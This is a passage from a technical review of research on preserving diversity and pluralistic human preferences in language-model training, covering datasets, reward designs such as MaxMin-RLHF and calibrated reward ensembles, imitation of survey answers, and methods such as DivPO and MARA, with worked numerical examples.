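Zhang and colleagues then collected human judgments of varied candidates in a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, with 66% in languages other than English. For the opening message of each conversation, raters saw three responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had written together and one default response. In later turns, the model wrote all four together.

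The dataset also records disagreement between raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and each choice is linked to the person who made it. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, each prompt has one rater, so the data can't show people disagreeing about the same candidates. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a consistent preference from a chance choice. For 44% of comparisons, raters also explained their choice.

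Recruiting a representative group was difficult. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and every rater needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers therefore identified a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches national targets for age, gender and ethnicity but isn't balanced by education.

All the candidates came from a single model, Llama, so the dataset covers only the differences Llama produced when asked for diverse values. The training experiment used PRISM prompts and GPT-4o's choices, so it did not test a model trained on the new human judgments. Zhang and colleagues expect later work with the dataset to provide the most meaningful validation.

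### Raters from different groups

A separate kind of experiment changes the raters while holding the candidate responses fixed. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, and about three people rated each response. All the prompts were about gender. The responses were also deliberately varied: an uncensored model wrote them, sometimes under instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

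The groups rated the same responses somewhat differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. These percentages are differences in odds, though the paper describes them as differences in the ratings.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups, with the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

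| Comparison | Scored on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These effects are small compared with the effect of tuning itself. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference in score between the model tuned on women's ratings and the one tuned on men's.

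GPT-4o-mini also applied one standard to every group. It gave a model tuned on Black participants' ratings a lower score for emotional awareness, but those participants might have judged the model differently. Two experts checked the scoring on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the groups would agree with it too.

Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings in all six groups. Tuning one model for women and another for men therefore still leaves most of the disagreement within each model's training data.

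Who rates the responses evidently affects what a model learns, so models tuned for different groups differ a little. The experiment can't show whether any one model gives more varied answers, because the researchers generated all test answers at temperature 0. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so it gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

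Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement over toxicity. The table shows the change in the toxicity score relative to the untuned model.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is informative, but judging from the table, the result may have other explanations.

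One difference is the amount of data each method keeps. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as taking a vote on each response. Requiring full agreement discards even more data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. With so little training data left, that method was unlikely to work well.

Another possible explanation is that the benefit comes largely from grades of judgment, which a developer could keep without representing the minority's view separately. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides disagreement by replacing several ratings with one number. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 become 1 under a majority vote but 2 after averaging and rounding, so the average still reflects the strong objection. An average can also be calculated when all three ratings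 differ and there is no majority. A finer scale helped in a similar way, with five-point ratings lowering toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 after the researchers converted them to two categories.

### Several criteria in one training set

The same experiment is a small test of varied criteria. People often rated a response well on one scale and badly on another. For example, 20.8% of the responses rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

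Ali and colleagues tuned models on toxicity ratings alone, on emotional awareness ratings alone and on both. Training on both lowered toxicity less than training on toxicity ratings alone (0.159 versus 0.243), and raised emotional awareness by almost the same amount as training on emotional awareness ratings alone (0.084 versus 0.083).

This experiment combined the criteria in an ordinary DPO objective and again tested the models at temperature 0, so it does not settle Xuan's prediction about varied criteria. It does show that a model trained on two criteria may do worse on one of them, an effect that a fuller test should measure.

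### One reward for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps opposing preferences separate until the last stage. It groups raters by the similarity of their choices and learns a reward for each group. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups.

A single reward can't represent two groups with opposed preferences. Suppose one group's reward gap between the river and glacier metaphors is +g and the other's is −g. If a developer uses a single gap d for both, the errors are |g − d| and |g + d|. These add up to at least 2g, so the gap is wrong by g or more for at least one group, however many comparisons the developer collects.

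The max-min objective can produce varied answers in this case. Suppose river fans give the river a reward of 1 and the glacier 0, and glacier fans do the reverse. A model that always writes about the river gives glacier fans an average reward of 0. An even split gives both groups 0.5, and any other split gives one group less. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the even split remains optimal even if the reference model makes the river 15 times as likely as the glacier. The split stays even as β is lowered, whereas lowering β would lead to collapse under a single reward that scores the two topics differently.

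The even split doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Even if 95% of raters are river fans, the model writes about the glacier half the time. The objective protects the worst-off group, but it doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size.

The variety also disappears if there is an acceptable compromise. Suppose both groups assign a reward of 0.6 to a third metaphor, such as a thawing stream, which is more than the 0.5 each group gets from the even split. If all three metaphors are equally likely under the reference model, the optimum at β = 0.01 gives the compromise more than 99.9% of the probability. The resulting model may be fair, since it almost always gives an answer both groups can accept, but it has still collapsed because it rarely gives the other good answers.

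The method also needs a way to compare rewards between groups. People's choices between responses determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every score for river fans would fit their choices equally well. Glacier fans would then always have the lower average, and the optimum would serve only that group. The developer has to choose a common zero point, which can determine whose preferences count.

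### Rewards that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups altogether. They train several reward models, give each a weight and treat it as a voter. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A:

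$$\sum_j q_j\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\bigr] = P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

Here q_j is the weight of reward model j, and the bracketed term is 1 when that model prefers A and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier population, 60% of raters rank the metaphors river, glacier, candle and 40% rank them glacier, candle, river. Two reward models, one for each ranking, reproduce the vote on every pair when weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can tune a separate language model on each reward and answer each request with one of the two, picked at random in proportion to the weights. With a small β and equal reference odds, each model nearly always gives its highest-reward answer, so users see the river about 60% of the time and the glacier about 40%, or 1.9 effective answers. A model tuned on a single pooled reward gave the glacier roughly 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

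Tuning several models on varied feedback is a direct way to produce varied outputs. The system as a whole is not fully collapsed, even if each model is. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users the answers from all the models, merging those answers into one response, or letting users choose the model that suits them.

Matching people's votes on every pair doesn't guarantee the right distribution of favourite answers. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among three responses A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or people might be spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so each response is the favourite of a third. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't recover the distribution of favourites, and that raters would have to rank larger sets or choose the best of several responses.

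Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is also NP-hard in general, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error for any pair of responses would be p(1−p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), regardless of the population's size. With eight people, the expected squared error would be at most 0.031, equivalent to being off by about 18 percentage points.

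The paper also proves that calibration doesn't require many outliers, which it defines as reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best single reward does. This guarantee is weak when people are divided. Even in the least contested of the paper's four datasets, an average of 84% of raters chose the majority response, so the best reward disagrees with a random rater about 16% of the time. The theorem then allows up to half the weight to go to reward models that disagree with people at least 48% of the time, which is close to random choice.

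### Testing the calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues build the collection one reward model at a time. They train the first to match the recorded vote shares, such as 0.6, which a majority label would round up to 1. They train each later model on the remaining errors, then adjust all the weights. They trained eight reward models this way for each of four datasets, all based on Llama 3 8B. People supplied the votes in three datasets, and other models supplied the scores in the fourth, PersonalLLM.

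Two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward used as a voter could. When preferences split 60/40, a single reward must vote 100/0, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. Improvement tapered off at around six reward models.

That baseline predicts 100/0, so it is easier to beat than a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, which can predict the 60/40 split exactly. The case for the collection rests on the next stage of training, where a small β turns a single model's reward gap into near-certainty, while separate models can keep the two sides' preferences separate. Testing that advantage requires comparing the answers of tuned language models.

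The paper doesn't run this test. As a substitute for tuning a language model on each reward, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 varied responses for 50 prompts from an SFT model without preference tuning, and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed considerably, and were most alike for the dataset of summaries. The method needs different rankings to work, but they don't show that the reward models represent different human views. Two of the datasets have only three or four raters per pair, so the recorded split between raters is a noisy estimate of the split in the population. Reward models trained on one another's remaining errors may partly be fitting that noise.

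## Experiments that train on varied human answers

Halpern and colleagues needed several reward models to reproduce the proportions of a divided vote. A developer can aim for the same proportions with one model by training it to imitate people's own answers.

### Imitating answers and ranking them

SFT makes the example answers more probable. If people give answer *a* with probability *p(a)* and the model gives it with probability *q(a)*, training minimizes

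$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the human answers, which training can't change, so the target of imitation is the population's own distribution.

A single reward gives a sharpened target. Take a population that splits 40/30/20/10 over four answers, and suppose raters choose between any two answers in proportion to those shares. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises each share to the tenth power and rescales:

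| Training | Most popular | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Ranking at β = 0.1 | 94.6% | 5.3% | 0.09% | under 0.001% | 1.1 |

Even a reward based on the human proportions doesn't make a model reproduce them. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model according to how common each answer was among real survey respondents in the same country. In the example above, a model that matched the population would receive an average reward of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, while a model that always gave the most popular answer would receive 0.40. Training reduced the standard deviation of the Qwen model's answers from 73% of the human figure to 21%.

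More data can't fix this because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, it can only bring a model closer to the optimum of its training objective, however far that optimum is from the population. With imitation, the optimum is to match the population that wrote the training answers.

### The collision ratio and its bound

The ratio R that Skobelev and colleagues use is the model's collision probability, C(q), divided by the population's, C(p). They prove that the gap between the two probabilities can't be large if the model imitates well:

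$$|C(q)-C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A collision involves two independent answers, so the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. That divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the gap is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

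SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right. If this divergence is 0.01 and the population's collision probability is 0.30, the model's collision probability must be between 0.20 and 0.40, so R is between 0.67 and 1.33.

The bound is much weaker for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens, which gives a bound of about 1.4, the square root of 2. This bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

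With limited data, a model's answers can end up with too little variety or too much. Suppose a population is split 50/50, and small samples lead half of all training runs to 70/30 and the other half to 30/70. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the population. Random errors of this kind always push toward collapse, while systematic errors can push either way. A model that still spreads its answers evenly over the 40/30/20/10 population's four options has a collision probability of 0.25, compared with the population's 0.30. The ratio is 0.83, so the model is over-dispersed. If it had started out favouring the popular answers too strongly, the ratio would be above 1.

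Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied after the smallest training sets and too repetitive after most of the larger ones. Models first trained to favour 32 common tokens had an average ratio of about 4.5 after 500 examples.

### Three surveys and a programming archive

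The main experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group by details such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Because the answer was a single letter, the researchers could read the model's probability for each option directly, without sampling. They compared these probabilities with the real answers for every question and group that had at least 60 respondents.

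Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. After fine-tuning on all the data, 1.5 to 4.7 million answers per survey, every median was between 0.99 and 1.02. Only about 3,000 answers were needed to bring all the medians within 10% of 1 and keep them there. With fewer answers, fine-tuning could move a median away from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's median rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

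A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right distribution, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured how much probability would have to move between options for the model's answers to match the human ones. The median fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. The typical gap in collision probability ended at 0.02–0.03, well below the bound of 0.11–0.21.

The results held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training, with median ratios of 1.01 to 1.05. But these respondents answered the same questions that appeared in the training data, which had an average of at least 12,500 answers per question. The experiment therefore shows that small models can learn how answers to a question split after seeing many of them, but not that they can predict the split on a new question.

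For longer answers, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, an archive of programming-contest entries. They measured how similar two programs were by counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. On the problems they could compare before and after training, the two Gemma models went from median ratios of 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97 each. The two Qwen models started over-dispersed, at 0.74 and 0.84, and rose to 0.92 and 1.00.

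The Qwen starting figures are less reliable because only 43% and 14% of those models' initial programs were valid Python, and the rest were excluded. The comparison also included valid programs that didn't solve the problem. Still, this is evidence that imitation can correct both too little and too much variety in longer answers when each problem has many human solutions.

### New questions and ordinary text

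Nobody has collected thousands of human answers to most of the prompts a chat model gets. Ziaei tested a situation closer to this by fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15 World Values Survey questions and testing it on six others. The spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human standard deviation to 68% after SFT, and to 62% after DPO on pairs of differing answers from contrasting respondents.

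The SFT result is hard to interpret because the model always gave its most probable answer. Even a perfect imitator would lose spread under this test, since it would always give the most common answer for each kind of respondent. Ziaei did test the DPO model with ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0, and its spread recovered only to 65%, so DPO itself had concentrated the answers. The DPO model's answers were still closer overall to the human distributions than the SFT model's, because spread is only part of the match.

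*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought the variance of simulated answers closer to that of human answers. However, the full distributions still differed significantly from the human ones on 21 of 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other.

In longer text, a model trained to imitate people can exaggerate their common habits. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on comments people wrote on essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's, and the model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did.

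Most supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data give a model little chance to learn the range of human answers. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found that training on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, which pairs instructions with demonstrations, made outputs less varied. They blame overfitting to the dominant patterns in small datasets and forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining. Their alternative training loss gives more weight to tokens to which the model still assigns too little probability, and discourages overconfidence. They report that it increased variety while keeping quality high.

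### Keeping the subjects from pretraining

In the surveys, more fine-tuning data brought variety closer to the human level. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that more SFT data made stories less varied. The results are compatible because the model moved toward its data in both cases, and general instruction data cover a narrower range of subjects than pretraining text.

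The annotations in the paper's title are not human ratings. They are short tags, such as a topic, a location or a character's name, that a language model (Qwen3-30B) wrote to describe each text. Training with them has three steps:

1. In pretraining, the developer puts tags before each passage, so the model learns which subjects are likely in a given context.
2. In SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags and a response. The developer trains almost entirely on the response, which leaves the tag probabilities roughly as pretraining set them.
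3. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes tags and then a response to match. The user sees only the response.

When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", the ordinary SFT model wrote about a girl named Alice. One of the annotation-trained model's samples began with the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein" and continued with a story about Mir Hussein and a woman named Amira.

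Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes and then fine-tuned them on about 939,000 examples. To measure variety, they used a judge model to give each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including main character, location and genre, and then averaged the entropy of the labels.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
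| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper's headline claim of a sixfold reduction in collapse comes from the largest model. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT at every size. The stories' quality is less certain, because the same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories and rated them. In one published sample, a soaring crime rate is followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

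Springer and colleagues also tested directly whether variety in the training data changes variety in the answers. They built training sets of about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the model's stories rose and fell with the variety in the data. GPT-4o-mini had written the training stories, so the result concerns varied examples in general, not human ones in particular. Annotation-anchored training made the outputs much less sensitive to the data. In a similar test that varied the narrator's persona, the data made almost no difference.

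A developer can't easily add the method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues left the tags out of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT's score than to the full method's.

### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models a skill of imitation that carries over to new questions. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers and chat preferences, collections of similar texts, and draws from probability distributions.

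Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs from it in random order. The model learns by SFT to predict each output. It has only the description when predicting the first output, so it does best by spreading probability over all the outputs that fit, in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to infer things such as how a particular person tends to answer. The researchers trained base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for one pass over about 38,800 such sequences.

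They tested coverage on 22 new tasks whose answers a program can check for validity. They sampled 100 answers per task and counted the different valid ones. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

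Most of Spectrum Tuning's advantage over the base model disappears once the prompt includes examples. Base models already give varied answers, but without examples fewer than 20% of the answers are valid. Spectrum Tuning mainly teaches the model to follow a description without losing that variety.

The results for matching human answers were similar. The models were tested on seven datasets, most of them human responses, from sources outside the training data. The average divergence from the target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.228 for instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 for Spectrum-tuned models. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost one. This is better evidence of generalization than the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, though in both cases the answers were choices from short lists.

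Varied data account for part of the gain. When the prompt contained a description but no examples, models that Sorensen and colleagues trained on the varied tasks gave 21.8 different valid answers, compared with 12.7 for models trained on the same number of examples from tasks that test knowledge or ability. The format mattered less in this setting. Training only on the first output of each sequence, which resembles ordinary SFT, did about as well as the full method.

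Human judges checked the Gemma models' responses to two sets of 100 open-ended chat prompts. On one set, the Spectrum-tuned model gave a larger number of distinct valid responses than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On the other set, it did no better than the base model, partly because it often failed to follow instructions such as "In five words".

### Does the variety survive preference tuning?

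In theory, starting from a reference model that already imitates the population well offers little protection against mode collapse. If the reference model matches the 40/30/20/10 population and raters' choices follow the same shares, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the most popular answer 96% of the time, slightly more than the 94.6% reached from a reference model that gives all four answers equally often.

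In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on human responses and then applied DPO to pairs from the same pool, so people had written both the preferred and the rejected response. DPO moved the models' outputs away from human responses in all four settings. Without the initial fine-tuning, the same DPO training moved outputs closer in three of the four. Preference pairs can evidently teach a model something about how people write, but if the model has already learned this by imitation, training on the pairs makes its outputs less like human responses.

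The test measured closeness to human responses rather than variety, but its result is consistent with the drop that Karouzos and colleagues found at the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Instruct.

Variety before reinforcement learning may be useful even if it doesn't last. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) added a term to SFT that encourages varied continuations at selected tokens, then trained two models further with reinforcement learning. Their average mathematics scores were 2.06 and 1.20 points higher than with ordinary SFT. The extra variety seems to have helped the models find better solutions during training, but the higher scores don't show that the final answers were more varied.

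A developer could instead train the model to imitate varied human answers last, after instruction tuning. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been instruction-tuned, and the variety of the models' answers still moved to the human level. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models, the number of different valid answers from a description alone rose from 11.7 to 33.4, almost as many as when they started from base models. But the later training may undo some of what made the model a useful assistant. Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving one best answer and for covering many.

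## Experiments that reward varied outputs

If people haven't written varied answers for a model to imitate, a developer can sample many responses from the model itself and adjust the training so that good but rare ones become more likely. Variety alone is easy to obtain, because a model that writes worse usually also writes less predictably. Comparisons of variety are therefore useful when the models are of similar quality.

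### Preferring the unusual good answer

Developers who build DPO pairs from a model's own responses often contrast the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how the pair is chosen and leave the rest of DPO alone. Their method, DivPO, has five steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model.
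2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Put the responses near the top score into one set and those near the bottom score into another. A parameter ρ gives the width of each band, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Take the most unusual response in the top set as the preferred one.
5. Take the most common response in the bottom set as the rejected one.

A response can be "unusual" because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the set, or because another language model picks it out as the most different. The pool below is invented and uses probability as the measure.

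| Response | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river that carries us to the sea. | 0.90 | 8% |
| Time is a river that never turns back. | 0.86 | 5% |
| Time is a glacier, grinding mountains into sand. | 0.82 | 0.6% |
| Time is a candle in a draughty room. | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| Time is, like, a river or something. | 0.35 | 6% |
| Time is a purple sandwich. | 0.30 | 0.001% |

The scores span 0.60, so at ρ = 25% the top set contains the responses scoring at least 0.75, which are the two good rivers and the glacier. The bottom set contains the vague river and the sandwich. DivPO therefore uses the glacier as the preferred response and the vague river as the rejected one. Ordinary DPO, which is equivalent to setting ρ = 0, would use the first river and the sandwich. At ρ = 50%, the candle enters the top set and replaces the glacier as the preferred response, so raising ρ favors rarer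 responses at the expense of quality.

The sandwich is the worst response in the pool, but DivPO doesn't reject it, because it is also the rarest. Training on such pairs alone does little to discourage rare nonsense.

### Personas and stories

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. Before training, it named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, so DivPO drew both answers in each training pair from the valid ones, and they differed only in rarity. Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs that contrasted valid with invalid answers to keep the model using the correct format.

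They then sampled 10,000 personas from each model. Variety here is the number of different values divided by the number of valid personas, averaged over names, cities and occupations. The DivPO rows use word frequency. "Online" means the pool comes from the current model at every training step.

| Training | Variety | Reward model score | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
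| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

Online DivPO's figure is 45.6 percentage points higher than online DPO's, which the paper's abstract describes as 45.6% more diverse attributes. It is more than six times online DPO's figure, at about the same quality. The untrained model's figure overstates its diversity, because fewer than half of its personas counted and smaller samples tend to have a larger share of new values.

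More varied outputs don't always resemble a human population more closely, though. Online DivPO produced about 6,500 different occupations across roughly 10,000 valid personas, or 65%. A real sample of 10,000 people would include many teachers and drivers, so the trained model may well be over-dispersed. DivPO rewards rarity without a target for how varied the outputs should be.

The story results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract's figure of 74.6% more diversity comes from a task in which the model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Compared with DPO, DivPO at ρ = 30% used 74.6% more different words across 16 lists, with a 6.4% lower reward model score. Compared with the untrained model, it used 13.6% more different words and scored 39.6% higher. Part of that higher score may come from meeting the five-word requirement more often, because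 the researchers gave a score of 0 to lists of any other length.

For full stories, the untrained Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list of keywords. DivPO affected these stories only through the keywords.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
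| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

For full stories, DivPO hardly improved the trade-off between quality and variety. At DPO's level of quality, it added one word. At ρ = 10%, its result falls almost exactly on a straight line between the untrained model and DPO, which gives about 734 words at that quality score. DivPO does let a developer choose a point on the trade-off, including points more varied than the untrained model.

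### Making every good answer equally likely

Choosing pairs differently leaves the DPO objective as it was. MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose after their analysis of the KL-regularized optimum, changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response that is most likely under the reference model. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Each good response y gets

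$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With these rewards, the closed-form optimum gives each good response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

which doesn't depend on y, so all the good responses are equally likely. If the river metaphor is 15 times as likely as the glacier under the reference model, and both pass the threshold, the glacier's reward becomes the river's plus 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27, at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the addition is only 0.0027. The original gap between two good responses disappears, so a developer who sets the threshold at 0.75 accepts that a response scoring 0.76 will be as common as one scoring 0.99.

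When asked to pick 1 or 2 at random, nearly all the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, but many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. Real user prompts have no natural threshold for a good response, so GX-Chen and colleagues counted the top-scoring part of each batch as good. RLOO, in the table below, is one of the two standard algorithms they had used before, and MARA replaced its rewards.

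| Training | Score on the training reward model | Kinds of answer in ten tries | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

The forward version scored nearly the same as RLOO and gave 0.74 more kinds of answer, a difference of about two standard errors. The wording became more varied, but embedding distance did not recover at all.

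MARA's rule may explain part of that pattern. It equalizes the probabilities of whole responses, so an idea with more good wordings still comes up more often, as with preference matching. The bonus for a good response also grows as its exact text becomes less likely, whether the idea or only the phrasing is unusual.

### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble starts before any KL penalty, with the practice of maximizing average reward. They study a model that chooses among a fixed list of answers, with one adjustable number (a logit) behind the probability of each. Let p_i be the probability of answer i and a_i its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, the odds between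 two answers change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by that answer's probability. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one therefore gains faster, and its growing lead speeds up its gains further.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 10% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer 85% of the time. According to the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the two correct answers have grown from 2:1 to more than 20:1. The model is then right 99% of the time, but it nearly always gives the same correct answer. This plausibly explains why ordinary runs on the 1-or-2 task overshot their optimum.

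Sinha and colleagues call the collapse a structural consequence of the objective, which is too strong when correct answers earn equal rewards. Any distribution over those answers then has the same expected reward, and the drift comes from how gradient steps move the logits. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues draw this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026). The equation also covers only average reward. With a KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds among correct answers, so the argument shows the direction of the reward term's effect but doesn't prove that a regularized run must collapse.

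The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an answer by the answer's probability, which developers estimate from a group of samples. Suppose that in a group of 16 correct responses, 12 give answer A and 4 give answer B. Each A response then earns 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B response earns 1/0.25, or 4. The group average is 2, so GRPO reinforces B and suppresses A until the two are equally likely. In general, the answers' probabilities become proportional to their original rewards.

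A target that makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Two answers that score 1 and 2 should appear 33% and 67% of the time, but adding 10 to both scores changes the target to 48% and 52%. A program that returns 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones has a natural zero, but fitting a reward model to comparisons determines only the differences between scores.

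The main test was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which a language model proposes explanations that fit some evidence. Researchers know the full list of valid explanations for each puzzle. The table shows the share of that list each trained model found with the same number of samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures from a top view | 32% | 90% |
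| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

Only valid answers count, so the gains don't come from looser standards. But the method was sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, the share ranged from 18% with groups of four samples to 44% with groups of 16, and some groups larger than 16 did worse.

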